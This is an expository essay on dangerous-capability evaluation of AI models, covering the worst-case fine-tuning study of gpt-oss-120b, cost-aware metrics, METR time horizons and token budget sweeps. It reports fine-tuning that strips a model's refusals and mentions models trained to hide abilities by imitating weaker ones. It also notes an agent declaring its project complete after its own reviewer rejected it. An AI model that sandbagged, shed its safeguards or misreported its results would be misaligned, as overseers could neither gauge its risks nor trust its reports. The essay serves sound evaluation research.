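In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so anybody could retrain it. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous retraining could make it, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an adversary who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

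That is a generous budget. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The study doesn't report the cost of its own fine-tuning runs, and OpenAI left cost estimates for later work.

The researchers made one version of the model that no longer refused harmful requests. They also used further reinforcement learning to make two specialised versions, one for biology with a web browser and one for hacking with a computer terminal. They skipped the third category in OpenAI's framework, AI self-improvement, because they judged the model far from the threshold and unlikely to gain much from a little more training. Evaluators face an opportunity cost here, since every fine-tuning run on one danger uses staff and chips that could have gone to another.

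For biology, they used four main tests. Expert scores were available for all of them:

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on and little-known knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
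| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

The model answered written questions very well but was still worse than experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. The first row also shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, so a good part of its later improvement came from no longer refusing, not from new biological skill.

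OpenAI's o3 was the main point of comparison, because the company had already judged it below the "High" threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and trailed it on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average.

The comparison with other open models was closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice test, slightly beat DeepSeek R1-0528 on published protocols, and was clearly ahead only on the unpublished ones. But Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools, so they were comparing gpt-oss near its best with the others as released. If anything, this exaggerates how much of an advance gpt-oss was, so the unequal treatment supports OpenAI's view that the release added little risk to what was already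 available. It also means that the study understates how dangerous the existing open models could have become with the same fine-tuning and tools.

### Hacking, voting and missing biology data

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of text, and five simulated networks that required a longer chain of steps. On professional-level challenges, the specialised model improved slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks without help. OpenAI had no measured human baseline for these tests, but expected a professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges.

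Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model's particular limitations. The model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general ones that the original training had already targeted, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. This doesn't mean hacking ability is generally hard to improve. The model is now well over a year old, and much stronger ones such as Astra have followed.

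The researchers also tried using more computation during the test. They had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times independently and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the score. Majority voting corrects occasional slips, but it can't correct a mistake the model usually makes. If a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong option more likely to win. Voting did help the human experts, whose most common answers scored 80%, compared with 63% for a strong individual. The experts probably made different mistakes from one another, while repeated samples from one model mostly share the same gaps.

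Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model of similar general ability. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, so o4-mini had seen roughly twice as much biology. Wallace and colleagues gave both models the same training to reduce refusals and found similar biology scores. Halving the data seems to have given little protection. They also took the result as a hint that an attacker might not gain much by restoring the data.

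I would be careful with that hint, because the two models differed in other ways and nobody ran the experiment of adding the data. 

Other studies have had more success with filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several in which filtering substantially reduced what models knew about biological risks, and suggests that the result depends on how developers do the filtering.

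Even this study may have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets, simple scaffolds and a lack of real-world software flaws for the model to practise on among the reasons. Outside reviewers caught some weaknesses before publication. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI responded by adding training data closer to the protocol tests and by reporting refusals separately. METR's remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would call a model "High". Without those scores, readers can see that gpt-oss did worse than o3 but can't tell how close it came to "High".

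### Choosing the data, the tasks and the stopping point

The evaluator's largest fine-tuning run should reflect what the relevant threat actor could afford. Smaller runs are also worth measuring, starting with 1, 10 and 100 examples, because a hidden ability would show up in the first few measurements. For reinforcement learning, the evaluator should report the number of attempts and the computation they used, since there may be no example answers to count.

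More of the budget should go to the quality of demonstrations than to their number. The experiments with Llama's answers suggest that fine-tuning on ten correct solutions by an expert may reveal more of a model's capability than fine-tuning on thousands from a weaker model. Relying on experts becomes a serious problem when the model may be better than any of those available, because nobody can then write demonstrations at its true level. Reinforcement learning is the natural alternative if the evaluator can recognise a good answer, but it only works if the model sometimes produces one.

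The effect of refusals needs to be measured separately from the effect of training. OpenAI reported scores for three versions of gpt-oss: as released, with refusals removed, and after specialised training. Comparing the three scores shows how much of the gain came from removing refusals and how much from the additional training.

The training tasks must be similar enough to the test to bring out the ability, without containing the answers. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained on 264 school-level, college-level and uncategorised challenges. They used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final score. They also blocked websites that contained solutions. One of the biology tests used protocols that experts had written from their own laboratory work and that were not available online.

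Evaluators should not use the final test to decide when to stop fine-tuning. If an evaluator checks the final test after every round and reports the best result, some of the apparent gain will be luck. The usual rule is to stop when the score on the separate validation tasks levels off or starts to fall. If that score is still rising when the money runs out, the evaluator should report that they found no ceiling.

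Overfitting means learning the training examples without getting better at the task. Suppose a model goes from 30% to 90% on its training tasks and from 30% to 34% on 100 new ones. Chance alone can easily move a score on 100 tasks by four or five points, so there is no good evidence of a real gain. Other patterns are less obvious:

| Pattern after fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A large gain from the first few examples, then little more | The model had the ability already, or had been refusing or misreading the format |
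| A slow gain that speeds up as the data grow | The training is teaching the ability |
| A gain on training tasks only | Memorisation |
| A gain on new tasks from the same source but not from another source | The model learned the habits of that source |
| A gain on new tasks from several sources | A real improvement, whether elicited or taught |

Two controls help with the doubtful cases. The evaluator can train a copy of the model on the same questions with the answers shuffled. Any improvement in this copy can't come from the content of the answers and probably comes from the format. The evaluator can also give the same training to a model known to be honest, since the auditing game showed that such models sometimes improve too.

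### When the evaluator can't fine-tune

Many outside evaluators can only send prompts to a finished model. They can put worked examples in the prompt, which takes little effort and sometimes achieves much of what fine-tuning would. But worked examples are a weak safeguard against a model that hides its abilities. In the auditing game, prompting failed against models that had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly.

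A developer may be willing to supply a "helpful-only" version of its model, which doesn't refuse requests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes prompting such a version from fine-tuning for a particular dangerous task, and the two methods support different claims about risk. If a helpful-only model scores low, refusal isn't the reason, but fine-tuning on the task might still have raised the score.

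If the developer agrees to run the training to the evaluator's specification, the evaluator should write the demonstrations and keep the final test private until the training is over. If the developer doesn't agree, an outsider can review the developer's own experiment, as METR did for gpt-oss. METR read a draft of the study, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier experiment on o4-mini. It could use these to find gaps in the method, but OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

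A score measured without fine-tuning is still useful for a model that customers can reach only through the developer's service, because most of them can't fine-tune it. It is no longer enough once the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. It may not be enough even before then if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of tampering used such services.

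## Choosing a measure that counts cost

Once the model is ready to test, the evaluator has to decide which number to report. Suppose two agents attempt the same set of tasks, first with $1 to spend on each task and then with $100:

| | Solved at $1 per task | Solved at $100 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 62% |
| Agent B | 50% | 80% |

A leads by 10 points at the small budget, and B leads by 18 at the large one. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests would publish an accurate score but, for many readers, the wrong ranking. Publishing the whole curve would be best, but people who set thresholds or compare models usually want a single figure. METR also reviewed the candidates for that figure in the July 2026 note that defines score curves. Each works for some shapes of curve and fails for others.

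### Measures of the agent alone

As before, s(x) is the score after spending x. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 1 point to A's score and 15 points to B's, the two curves cross at about $5.

Score at fixed spending is s(x̄), where x̄ is a budget the evaluator picks in advance. Most published scores use this measure. It works when performance levels off below x̄, but fails when performance keeps rising, as B's does. Some evaluators choose a low budget because the strongest models solve nearly everything at a high one, so the test no longer separates them. This is reasonable for ranking models but poorly suited to measuring how much they can do.

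Score at the plateau is s(x) at the point where further spending adds less than some small amount. A has a plateau, since a hundredfold increase in spending raised its score by only two points. B has none within the tested range, and the measure is undefined for an agent that never levels off. Evaluators should look for a plateau over doublings or tenfold increases in spending, because a rising score can look flat over a few dollars. Going from $99 to $100 adds less than a tenth of a point to B's score, but on the same assumption the next $900 would add 15 points.

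The spending needed for a fixed score, s⁻¹(s̄), is the smallest amount at which the agent reaches a target score s̄. For a target of 55%, A needs no more than $1 and B needs about $2.15. For 70%, B needs about $22, and A has no figure because it doesn't reach 70% even with $100. The measure suits questions about how quickly a known ability is getting cheaper. It would be enough on its own if each new model did the same things as the last one for a tenth of the price. But METR suspects that new models make their biggest difference at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price.

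Returns to spending is the slope of the curve. There are two common versions:

- points gained per tenfold increase = [s(x₂) − s(x₁)] ÷ log₁₀(x₂/x₁)
- elasticity = log(s(x₂)/s(x₁)) ÷ log(x₂/x₁)

The first gives 1 for A and 15 for B. The second gives about 0.007 and 0.10, so doubling B's budget multiplies its score by about 1.07. Real curves may follow neither pattern, in which case the slope depends on where the evaluator measures it. The slope also doesn't show how high the success rate is, so an agent that climbs from 1% to 31% gains as many points per tenfold step as B. Every curve eventually flattens because a success rate can't exceed 100%. METR suggests that evaluators who care about reliability convert a success rate p into −log₁₀(1 − p), the "number of nines", which is 1 at 90%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%, and has no upper limit.

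METR's note also describes a score that subtracts the cost. In the simplest case, a solved task is worth V dollars to whoever runs the agent, and the adjusted score is the highest value of s(x) − x/V across all budgets x. If we consider only the two budgets in the table and a solution is worth $10, A's adjusted score is 50% and B's is 40%, both at the $1 budget. If a solution is worth $1,000, A stays near 60% and B reaches 70% by spending $100. B overtakes A when a solution is worth more than $495. This score is difficult to use because somebody has to choose V, and a company automating its paperwork would choose a very different value from a criminal gang looking for a software flaw.

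### Cost-of-pass

Cost-of-pass, which Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success:

cost-of-pass = C ÷ R

At the low budget, A costs $1 ÷ 0.60 = $1.67 per success and B costs $1 ÷ 0.50 = $2.00. At the high budget, A costs $161 and B costs $125, so the ranking flips here too.

These four figures imply that $100 attempts are a waste of money only if a new $1 attempt at a task has the same chance of success no matter how many have already failed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

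Suppose an agent with this profile pays $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time on the mixed third. Its average success rate is 50%, which gives a cost-of-pass of $2. But the true cost is $1 for an easy task, $2 for a mixed one and infinite for a hard one, because retrying never helps. B's extra 30 points at $100 may come entirely from tasks that it could never solve for $1. Evaluators should calculate cost-of-pass for each task and report the share of tasks the agent never solved. They should also add the cost of checking answers, because somebody has to recognise a success before the retries can stop.

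The formula also works for people, and Erol and colleagues use it to find the cheapest producer for each problem. An expert who reliably solves a task for $90 is a better buy than either agent at the high budget, but a much worse one at the low budget. A sensible buyer would try the cheap agent first on tasks where it has some chance of success and send the rest to the expert.

### METR's time horizon

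A comparison with people can make a score easier to interpret. If an agent matched the same amount of human work on every kind of task, evaluators could even predict how it would do on a new task without running it. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR calculates it in three steps:

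1. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock, usually about four times per task in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. The geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours, which is twice the one and half the other, so a single very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
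3. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of length t.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the chance is exactly 50%. Turning the equation round gives the horizon at any success rate p, as METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions:

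horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is 4 hours, the 80% horizon is 1 hour when β is 1 and 15 minutes when β is 0.5. Two agents with the same h can therefore differ a good deal in reliability.

A 4-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 4-hour horizon also doesn't mean that managers can hand over every shorter job. Thomas Kwa points out in a note for METR (2026) that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks.

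### Few long tasks, and budgets left open

In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, which has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Only 31 of them take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the other 26. The previous version had few tasks in the range where the progress of 2025 took place. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

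With so few tasks, the results for strong models are very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some require judgement that a program can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks keep models from reaching the top of the scale, but they make it even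 harder to time people, because few contractors will spend a month on a baseline.

METR acknowledges that the time-horizon method does not fully specify people's or agents' budgets for tokens, experiments, calendar time or queries to the scoring program. This matters little if the agent levels off at a cost far below a person's wage, but a great deal if it is still improving when its spending approaches that wage. AISI's sixfold jump on hacking tasks shows how much a larger token budget can change a horizon.

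The human completion times are also imprecise. METR asked contractors to finish as fast as they could and discarded failed attempts, reasoning that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if two people finish in 2 and 8 hours and two more give up after 8, the geometric mean of the successful times, 4 hours, is too low an estimate of how long the task typically takes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

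*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a different flaw. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. The two statisticians instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

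Horizons at higher success rates draw the harshest criticism. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* concludes that METR's figures at 80% success are about ten times too high, because they are calculated for a task of typical difficulty for its length and don't account for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Kwa accepts that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, since the curve has only two parameters and a better result on very long tasks can lower the 80% figure.

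*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizon estimates with records from real work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's tasks. The comparison is loose because Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into METR-style estimates instead of running the models on METR's tasks, and because the companies' tasks are messier. But a gap that size is hard to explain by conversion error alone, and it fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks.

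The trend in time horizons is the most reliable result. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with version 1.1. The time horizon can be used with some confidence to judge whether models have improved over two years, but it is a poor way to decide which of two recent models is ahead or whether a model has crossed a threshold of a particular number of hours.

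### Short budgets and long ones

A single horizon also doesn't show how the comparison between people and agents changes as both get more time. In RE-Bench, a research-engineering benchmark that METR published in 2024, human experts and AI agents had the same total time to work on the same problems, such as making a training program run faster. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts had a narrow lead with eight hours, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

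The exact hours at which the lead changed are long out of date, but the pattern has lasted longer. PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, showed a similar change of lead, and in July 2026 METR still considered the pattern a good description of agents. By then, developers had started to use harder comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the document published with the model, compares its scores with those that people reached after fixed amounts of time, such as 8 or 40 hours.

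Passing such a bar gives only a lower bound on an agent's human equivalent. An agent that beats a person's 40-hour score could have a human equivalent of 41 hours or 400 on that task. METR instead keeps the agent's actual score and looks up how long a person would need to match it. This time is s_H⁻¹(s_A(x̄)), where s_H is the human curve, s_A the agent's, and x̄ the agent's budget. This method gives more information per run, but the evaluator has to know the whole human curve, and testing a person for 40 hours is expensive even once.

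### Where the human and agent curves cross

In symbols, the expenditure horizon is the largest x, in dollars, for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x). A buyer with more than that to spend would do better to hire a person.

Suppose human work improves a program by 1% for every $2,500. An agent finds a 1% improvement for $600 and then nothing more. At $600 the agent is well ahead, since a person would have managed only about a quarter of a percent. At $2,500 they are level, and beyond that the person leads, so the expenditure horizon is $2,500. If engineers make the agent ten times cheaper, so that it finds the same improvement for $60, the horizon is still $2,500. The horizon depends mostly on how much improvement the agent can find, and only weakly on how cheaply it finds it.

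Two related measures do reflect efficiency. The cost saving is the largest difference between what a person would charge for a result and what the agent spends on it. In this example, it rises from $1,900 to $2,440. The relative cost at a fixed score is the human's cost divided by the agent's, which rises from about 4 to about 42.

A buyer can't get 2% just by running the agent twice. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain types of improvement. They find those quickly, and a second run mostly finds the same ones again. A person works more slowly but can find other types.

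The expenditure horizon fails if the agent is better at every budget, because the curves never cross. In that case, METR suggests using the relative cost at a fixed score. The horizon is also unstable if the two curves have similar slopes, since a small error in either can move the crossing a long way.

### The NanoGPT contest

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the record from about 45 minutes to less than two. The speedrun is a good test case because progress has been steady, each result is fairly cheap to check, and at least one technique invented for it is now used to train much larger models.

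To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. These records took about 142 hours and together improved the time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. A language model that read the code behind every record estimated 10 hours per 1%. It had underestimated the hours for the six records, and correcting for this raised its estimate to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 of labour per 1% improvement.

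METR then started six models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chip time over five days. Chip time for experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and probably used them wastefully. The human estimate leaves out chip time, but the two contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on it across 25 records, so including it would add less than a tenth to the cost of their labour.

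All six agents seemed to make progress, but when METR ran their solutions again, more than 40 times each, the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared because they had come from noise in the timings. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants of its solution. If a timing is typically off by 0.3% in either direction, the luckiest of 650 variants that are no faster will look about 0.9% faster, which is close to the whole of GPT-5.5's real gain. Keeping the best result so far favors variants with lucky timings, so any evaluation that reports a running best on a noisy score needs to test the final solution again.

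After re-testing, the horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. Opus 4.8 had improved the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, about as much as one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, but would have rejected the others as too brittle. One of these was a trick that stopped training the moment the model first hit the target. The maintainer liked some changes, including GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data, but described most of the agents' changes as fiddling with settings.

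The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models changes in the first row. The $14,400 in the last row exceeds the spending limit for a single run, so it depends on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing further. The percentage improvements are more reliable than the dollar figures, and evaluators who use this method should report both.

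Contamination was also a problem. METR had first started the agents from a record set in November 2024. Two models could list improvements that contestants had made after that date, and one wrote that it would apply them, so METR discarded those runs as evidence. When METR asked all the models about records set after the March 2026 starting point, none could identify any. It could not rule out that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on the contest itself, which would inflate the agents' early results and leave them fewer improvements to find later.

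Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the newest models in the study, but both companies have since released stronger ones, so the $3,000 figure applies to an earlier generation and doesn't show what a current model would achieve. The study also tested agents working alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more recent pilot in which people worked with AI on a different problem. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, and METR randomly assigned each of them to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This comparison measures the human working time needed to reach a fixed score. It doesn't show how either model would do without a person, or how much the tokens cost.

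### What a human baseline leaves out

All these comparisons treat the human curve as fixed, but it depends on who the people were and how they worked. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. Task lengths don't include the time spent on that preparation, just as the agent's token count doesn't include its pre-training. Leaving both out is reasonable for a buyer, who doesn't pay directly for either. But it means that a "two-hour task" takes two hours for someone with years of preparation, and could take a novice much longer without being any harder for the agent.

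The NanoGPT interviews show that a few hours of work can depend on much more preparation. One contestant's first record took about 70 hours, mostly spent learning the program and the rules, while the latest took ten minutes. The same contestant estimated another 500 hours of thinking and chatting about ideas over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of 18 records, and contestants reported only about 24 hours for an average record, so including the extra time would more than double the hours counted for human progress. Counting only a contestant's own hours also leaves out the work behind borrowed ideas. METR estimates that an original improvement takes about eight times as much work per 1% gain as one copied from elsewhere, because somebody else has already done the research behind the copy.

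Familiarity with the codebase has the opposite effect. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the contractors start them without knowing the code, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has maintained a program for years knows which file to open and which obvious fix will fail. METR says that its task lengths probably overstate how long such a person would need. An agent that completes a task that takes a contractor eight hours may therefore have done only an hour or two of work for the maintainer. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the right comparison depends on whom the agent would replace. An outsider attacking an unfamiliar network is in much the same position as the contractor, while an engineer at an AI company is more like the maintainer.

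Pay affects how hard people try. METR's contractors earned extra for speed or success, but a commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, notes that METR has acknowledged weaknesses in the incentives. The post instead measures a model's horizon as the task length at which people and the model do equally well, and finds that Opus 4.5 had more or less caught up with the contractors. If better-motivated people did twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 36 minutes, and the projected date at which AI matches people would move from early to late 2026. As with the other objections, the horizon's level is much less certain than its trend.

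The assumed wage also determines how hours convert to dollars. METR's $150 an hour corresponds to a salary of $300,000, which it considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. In a country where a good engineer earns $60 an hour, the same 16 hours of work cost about $1,000, and GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon falls from $2,300 to around $160 with no change in what the model did. Reports of human baselines should therefore list hours and wages separately, so that readers can substitute their own wage. They should also include how many people tried and failed, how long those people worked before stopping, and whether they had seen the code before.

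## Setting the token budget

Evaluators must decide when to stop the agent, whichever measure they report. Most use a token budget, often the one chosen by earlier users of the same benchmark. If the agent was still making progress when the budget ran out, the score is only a lower bound. To check for this, the evaluator can sweep the budget, which means measuring the score at many budgets, from small to very large, and looking at the shape of the curve.

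### Running the sweep

To find the score at different token budgets, evaluators can run each attempt once with a cap of 10 million tokens and record how many tokens it had used when it succeeded, as McFadyen and colleagues did. This gives the score at every budget up to the cap. Running the whole test separately with caps of 1, 2, 5 and 10 million would take up to 18 million tokens for each attempt at each task.

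Cutting long attempts short can give different results from running an agent on a small budget it knows about. METR (2026) points out that the two methods are comparable only if an agent's behaviour depends on what has happened so far and not on what it expects to happen. An agent that knows it has 10 million tokens may spend the first 3 million exploring, and so appear to have achieved nothing at 1 million. If it had known it had only 1 million, it might have gone straight for a simple solution. Cutting long attempts short therefore tends to understate performance on small budgets. Evaluators who care about cheap misuse should add some runs in which they tell the agent about the small budget.

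The token budget belongs on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies it by the same amount. A success rate that rises 5 points with every doubling then appears as a straight line, whereas on an ordinary axis it would seem to have almost stopped rising.

Evaluators also need to say which tokens they count. At every step, the scaffold normally sends the model the whole history of the attempt, so the model repeatedly rereads the earlier steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the agent has processed about 0.9 million tokens after 30 steps and 3.7 million after 60. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that coding agents use about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question, and that this repeated input accounts for most of the cost. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads or writes, including its reasoning. *When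 Agents Slow Down* also counts cached input, which is text the provider has stored from an earlier step and usually charges much less for. Counting only the model's output would give a far smaller number for the same run.

An agent may also use far fewer tokens than its cap allows. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents could check their remaining money, computing and time at any point, and both spent less than half the money budgeted for tokens. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Doubling the cap has no effect if the agent stops before reaching it. *When Agents Slow Down* resumed any session that ended early until it had used the full 100 million tokens. Evaluators should do the same or at least report the tokens used alongside the cap.

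Comparing attempts that happened to use different numbers of tokens doesn't produce a curve of score against token budget. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* finds that higher token use doesn't go with higher success, but agents use more tokens on hard problems and fail at them more often. Comparisons between models have a similar problem. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of circuit-layout tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Astra used its tokens more efficiently, but these results don't show what either model would have scored with half or double the budget.

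### How much the usual budgets miss

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest sweep so far, testing six models on five benchmarks. The models, three successive ones from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, were released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model used the same simple scaffold and made five attempts at each task with feedback on its answers and five without. Whenever the history of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, so attempts could continue far beyond the amount of text a model can take in at once.

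They compared the score at their own cap with the score at the budget other evaluators usually allow. Where the usual budget was a range, they took the top of it. The last column of the table divides the gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
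| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot from model to model, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so the averages of about 12 points are rough. The TerminalBench gain was small, at 1.3 points, but the slope is fairly steep because the cap was only 1.4 times the top of the usual range. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

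AISI's blog post on this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%, which seems to contradict the two software results. The results differ mainly because the post starts from 1 million tokens, while the paper starts from 7.3 million on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, after most of the improvement has already happened. The post's percentages are also probably relative increases. It gives about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, and in the paper FrontierMath rose 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, to about 62%, which is a relative increase of 23%.

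Raising the token cap further could, on its own, have changed the results only of attempts that ran out of tokens. When the models got no feedback, these made up only 6% of attempts on FrontierMath and about a third on TerminalBench. In that setting, the scaffold stopped an attempt if the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and this rule ended at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench.

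### Testing for a plateau

McFadyen and colleagues test whether a curve has levelled off by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the token budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) gives the gain per tenfold increase. If an agent scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million, the gain is 3 ÷ 0.30, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The score is still rising, and if it continued at that rate it would reach 53% at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau.

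By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. All ten models in hacking challenges that AISI had run earlier, with a cap of 50 million, were also still improving. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The other benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the newer ones mostly kept improving. AISI had also tested five models on The Last Ones, a long simulated attack, with a cap of 100 million tokens. The oldest and the newest levelled off, probably because the oldest was stuck and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

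The test is very sensitive to chance. A slope of 1 point per tenfold increase is a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes exceed that. With the 12 tasks from FrontierMath, a single late success among 60 attempts gives a slope of 5.5. Even with no late successes in those 60 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 5%, for a slope of more than 16. Evaluators should report the number of late successes along with the slope, and they need several hundred attempts to call a curve flat with much confidence.

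A curve can also flatten because something other than the token budget stopped the agent, such as a limit on steps or time, or a scaffold that loses track of the history. In *AnalogLayoutWorld*, the smaller model GLM-5.3 Flash hit the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts, and Astra never did. Giving GLM-5.3 Flash more tokens without more time would not have helped in those 51 attempts. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) recommends measuring a long run by total tokens rather than clock time, because clock time also depends on the speed of the model and the marking program, and on how many agents work in parallel.

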